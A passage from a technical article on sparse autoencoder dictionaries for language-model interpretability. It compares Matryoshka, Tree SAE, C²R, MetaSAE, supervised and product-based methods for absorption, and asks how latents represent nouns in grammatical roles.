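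Other groups seem to reflect ambiguity. "How did you guys meet?" mainly activates one of the latents for "how", and "how difficult this issue is" mainly activates another. But "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activates several.

The possessive *'s* comes closest to a grammatical role. Three Gemma latents respond to different kinds of owner, such as a named person, a person described in general terms ("the plaintiff") or a thing. The role is the same each time, so this dictionary seems to split a role according to what fills it. A role-specific latent for "actor" would instead distinguish between uses of the same filler in different roles. Clarke and colleagues found these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such groups are.

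The groups were smaller and rarer in wider dictionaries. The by-product view would explain this if one latent for a combination had replaced several latents for its parts. Clarke and colleagues instead suggest that finer latents act more independently.

However, co-occurrence is a poor way to find role variants, because they are never active together at the noun's own token. *Actor as subject* and *actor as object* could be grouped together only if another latent, such as a role-neutral one for "actor", were often active with each of them, as the eighth latent is with each of the seven days.

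### Nested and tree-structured dictionaries

Matryoshka training puts the latents in a fixed order. The autoencoder must reconstruct each activation several times, first with only a small group from the start of the list and then with larger and larger groups. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 ,$$

where $m$ runs over the chosen group sizes.

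The earlier calculation for the word "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the S-latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is in a later one. With separate latents, the smallest group reconstructs the S-part of "short" and leaves a squared error of 1. If the S-latent does not fire on "short", the group reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. This increase of 1 is far larger than the 0.06 by which absorption reduced the sparsity penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$.

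*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a first-letter absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka autoencoders, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, on Gemma-2-2B with 40 active latents per token. The Matryoshka autoencoders' nested dictionaries reconstruct the activations somewhat less accurately.

Nesting does not make latents reproducible. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore trained a Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 latents repeatedly, keeping after each round only the encoder directions of the latents that mattered most for the model's next-token predictions. After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. New dictionaries that start from this core did better on several benchmark scores. However, they share the core's encoder directions by construction,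 so their agreement is not evidence that independent training would find the same directions. A core this small is also unlikely to include a latent for a particular noun in a particular role.

*Tree SAE* gives latents explicit parents. A latent can be active only if its parent is active, so the S-latent stays active whenever a "short" latent below it is active. During training, the method moves unused latents to parents that need more children. On GPT-2 Small, the resulting dictionaries did about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries on absorption and splitting. They reconstructed the activations better, and more of their parent-child pairs made sense. Their main weakness is that many latents are never active.

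Both methods suit concepts that divide into kinds, as dogs divide into breeds. Subject and object are roles an actor can have, not kinds of actor. *Actor as subject* is equally a special case of *actor* and of *subject*, but in a tree it can have only one parent. If the 77 occupations are the parents, the tree needs another 154 latents below them, and nothing connects *actor as subject* with *chef as subject*.

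The small groups in a Matryoshka dictionary might still favour role-neutral latents, since 79 separate latents for nouns and roles can fit where 154 latents, one for each noun in each role, cannot. This should depend on the angle between the model's directions for a noun's two roles. Suppose there is room for only one latent for the actor, and both roles are equally common. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length one, a latent halfway between them leaves a squared error of 0.5 in either role. A latent for just one role leaves no error in that role and an error of 1 in the other, which also averages 0.5. The halfway latent does better only if the directions overlap. Nested training therefore gives no reason to expect a role-neutral latent when the echo features are perpendicular, and if one role is more common, the latent for that role does better.

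### Penalties on similar and composite latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, leave the order of latents alone and add a penalty that depends on a whole batch of inputs. They pair each latent $i$ with the latent $j$ whose decoder direction is most similar. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions, or 0 if the cosine is negative, the penalty for the pair is

$$\rho^2\left(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_n f_i(x_n)^2} + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_n f_j(x_n)^2}\right),$$

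where $n$ runs over the inputs in the batch. Suppose a concept occurs with strength 1 in 100 of them. If one latent covers every case, the square roots add up to 10. If two latents cover 50 cases each, they add up to 14.1. The penalty therefore favours a single latent that covers every case.

The table gives averages over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and a sparsity setting of 100. The orthogonality penalty is an earlier method that pushes similar decoder directions apart. The output score would be 1 if the reconstructions left the model's predictions unchanged.

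| Training method | Absorption | Cosine with nearest latent | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| Consistency penalty (C²R) | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption and the lowest output score, but the output scores were all very close. The number of latents per first letter ranged only from 1.04 to 1.10 across methods. When Jin and colleagues removed the $\rho^2$ weight from their penalty, absorption fell further but reconstruction became much worse, so a low absorption rate alone does not show that a dictionary is good.

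For roles, the penalty's effect depends on how similar the model's directions are. If the actor's directions as subject and as object are perpendicular, $\rho$ is 0 and the penalty has no effect on the pair. If each direction is an equal sum of a noun part and a role part, and those parts are all perpendicular, the weight $\rho^2$ is 0.25. In the two-dimensional binding example, the cosine was 0.95, so the weight would be 0.90. The penalty would then strongly favor merging the two latents, even though the small difference between their directions is what distinguishes the actor who sees from the actor who is seen. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

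In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) targets composite latents instead. Leask and colleagues trained their meta-SAE on a finished dictionary, whereas Levinson trains the dictionary and a meta-SAE together. The dictionary is penalized for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct from a few shared parts. This should discourage a latent for *actor as subject* if its direction is the sum of a noun part and a role part, but have little effect on perpendicular echo features.

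In practice, the method split some latents. An ordinary dictionary for GPT-2 Large had one latent for the word "let". The jointly trained dictionary had three in its place, for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission. It also separated "too" in "too hot" from "too" in "me too".

Across the whole dictionary, the average correlation strength between latents fell by 7.5%, and reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. An automated explanation score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary dictionary. The single "let" latent scored 0.64, and its three replacements scored 0.65, 0.27 and 0.50. Early results on Gemma 2 9B are similar but tentative, because Levinson had not fully trained the dictionaries being compared.

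Having three latents for "let" instead of one makes it easier to tell permission from suggestion but harder to find every "let", since that requires finding all three latents. The uses of "let" are closer to roles than topics are, because they concern what the word does in its sentence. Levinson did not test whether a noun's latents change when the noun moves from subject to object.

### Labels and products

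Supervised dictionaries start from a list of concepts. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) give each labelled concept its own block of ten latents. A block has the same learned values wherever its concept occurs and is zero everywhere else, so the method needs no encoder or sparsity penalty.

They tested the method on about 1,500 prompt embeddings for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. The training prompts left out some combinations, such as blond hair with blue eyes in certain scenes. They then replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair and generated the images. In the more than 50 images they inspected, the hair colour always changed correctly, though other details sometimes changed too. They suspect that hair colour may be an easy case.

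With separate labels for nouns and roles, this design cannot show who sees whom, a limit it shares with any plain sum of features. Labels for pairs, such as *actor as subject*, would record which noun has which role. But the method could not build a pair that never occurred in training, because that pair's block would have no learned values.

Multiplying latents might seem to solve this problem. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, added two components to a top-k dictionary of 50,000 latents for the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. One is a further linear combination of the active latents. The other uses their pairwise products,

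$$\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,(v_i \odot v_j),$$

where each latent has a learned vector $v_i$ and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

Training all the parts together cut the reconstruction error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162, but the products contributed little. Claflin also measured how much the reconstructions distort the model's predictions. The linear component alone reduced this distortion by 50.9%, and both components together by 51.9%. The behavioural tests concerned formality and emotion rather than roles. Changing one unit that draws on the products affected formal and informal emotional words differently. However, Claflin chose that unit from 7,500 for its sensitivity to these contrasts, and the evidence for the interaction was modest ($p = 0.027$).

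The product of an "actor" latent and a *subject* latent would identify the pair at the noun's own token. At the full stop, products of role-neutral latents could not distinguish two sentences that activate the same latents equally strongly, because the products would be equal too. A factored dictionary has to multiply each noun by its own role before adding the results, as the tensor product formula does, and Zhang and McCoy had to supply those roles by hand.

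### Finding every mention of the actor

Suppose a researcher wants a latent that detects every sentence mentioning an actor. The test sentences about actors all begin with "The actor". One latent is active on all of them and on none of the sentences about chefs, so it looks like a perfect detector.

The real texts contain 1,000 sentences about actors, with the actor as subject in 600 and as object in 400. If the latent actually represents *actor as subject*, it finds the 600 and misses the 400, so its precision is still 100% but its recall is 60%. The researcher can't detect the misses from the latent's activation, which is zero both when there is no actor and when the actor is the object.

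A better search would start with examples of "actor" as subject and object, in active and passive sentences and with many different verbs, then look for latents that are active on the cases the first latent misses. If a single latent covers *actor as object*, adding it would bring recall to 100%. Labelled examples are more reliable for finding it than searching for latents with similar directions or latents that co-occur. If the object cases are instead spread over dozens of latents, each for a few verbs, collecting them all becomes impractical.

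Reading latents in groups is most useful when researchers don't yet have a list of concepts to look for. It is also necessary when a latent's meaning depends on which others are active, as with the supposed Tuesday latent. A researcher who wants to know how a dictionary divides up "actor" also needs to inspect the whole group to check whether each latent responds to the role, the verb or the topic.

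When labelled examples of a known concept exist, a supervised probe usually detects it better than a latent does. Martin-Linares and Ling cite SAEBench results in which simple classifiers on raw activations often matched or beat latents when labels were available. A probe can also detect a concept whose direction depends on its role. If the actor has perpendicular echo features $v$ and $Av$ of equal length, a probe with the direction $v + Av$ responds equally to both.

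The probe needs varied examples as much as the latent search does. If its training sentences have actors only as subjects, it may rely on features of subjects and fail on objects, as the probes did on new combinations in the artificial data. The researcher should train it on both roles and hold out some combinations of role, verb and sentence type for testing. Even an accurate probe may be a poor tool for steering the model, but it can help find latents that the search missed. The best place to look for them is in sentences where the probe detects an actor but the chosen latent is inactive.
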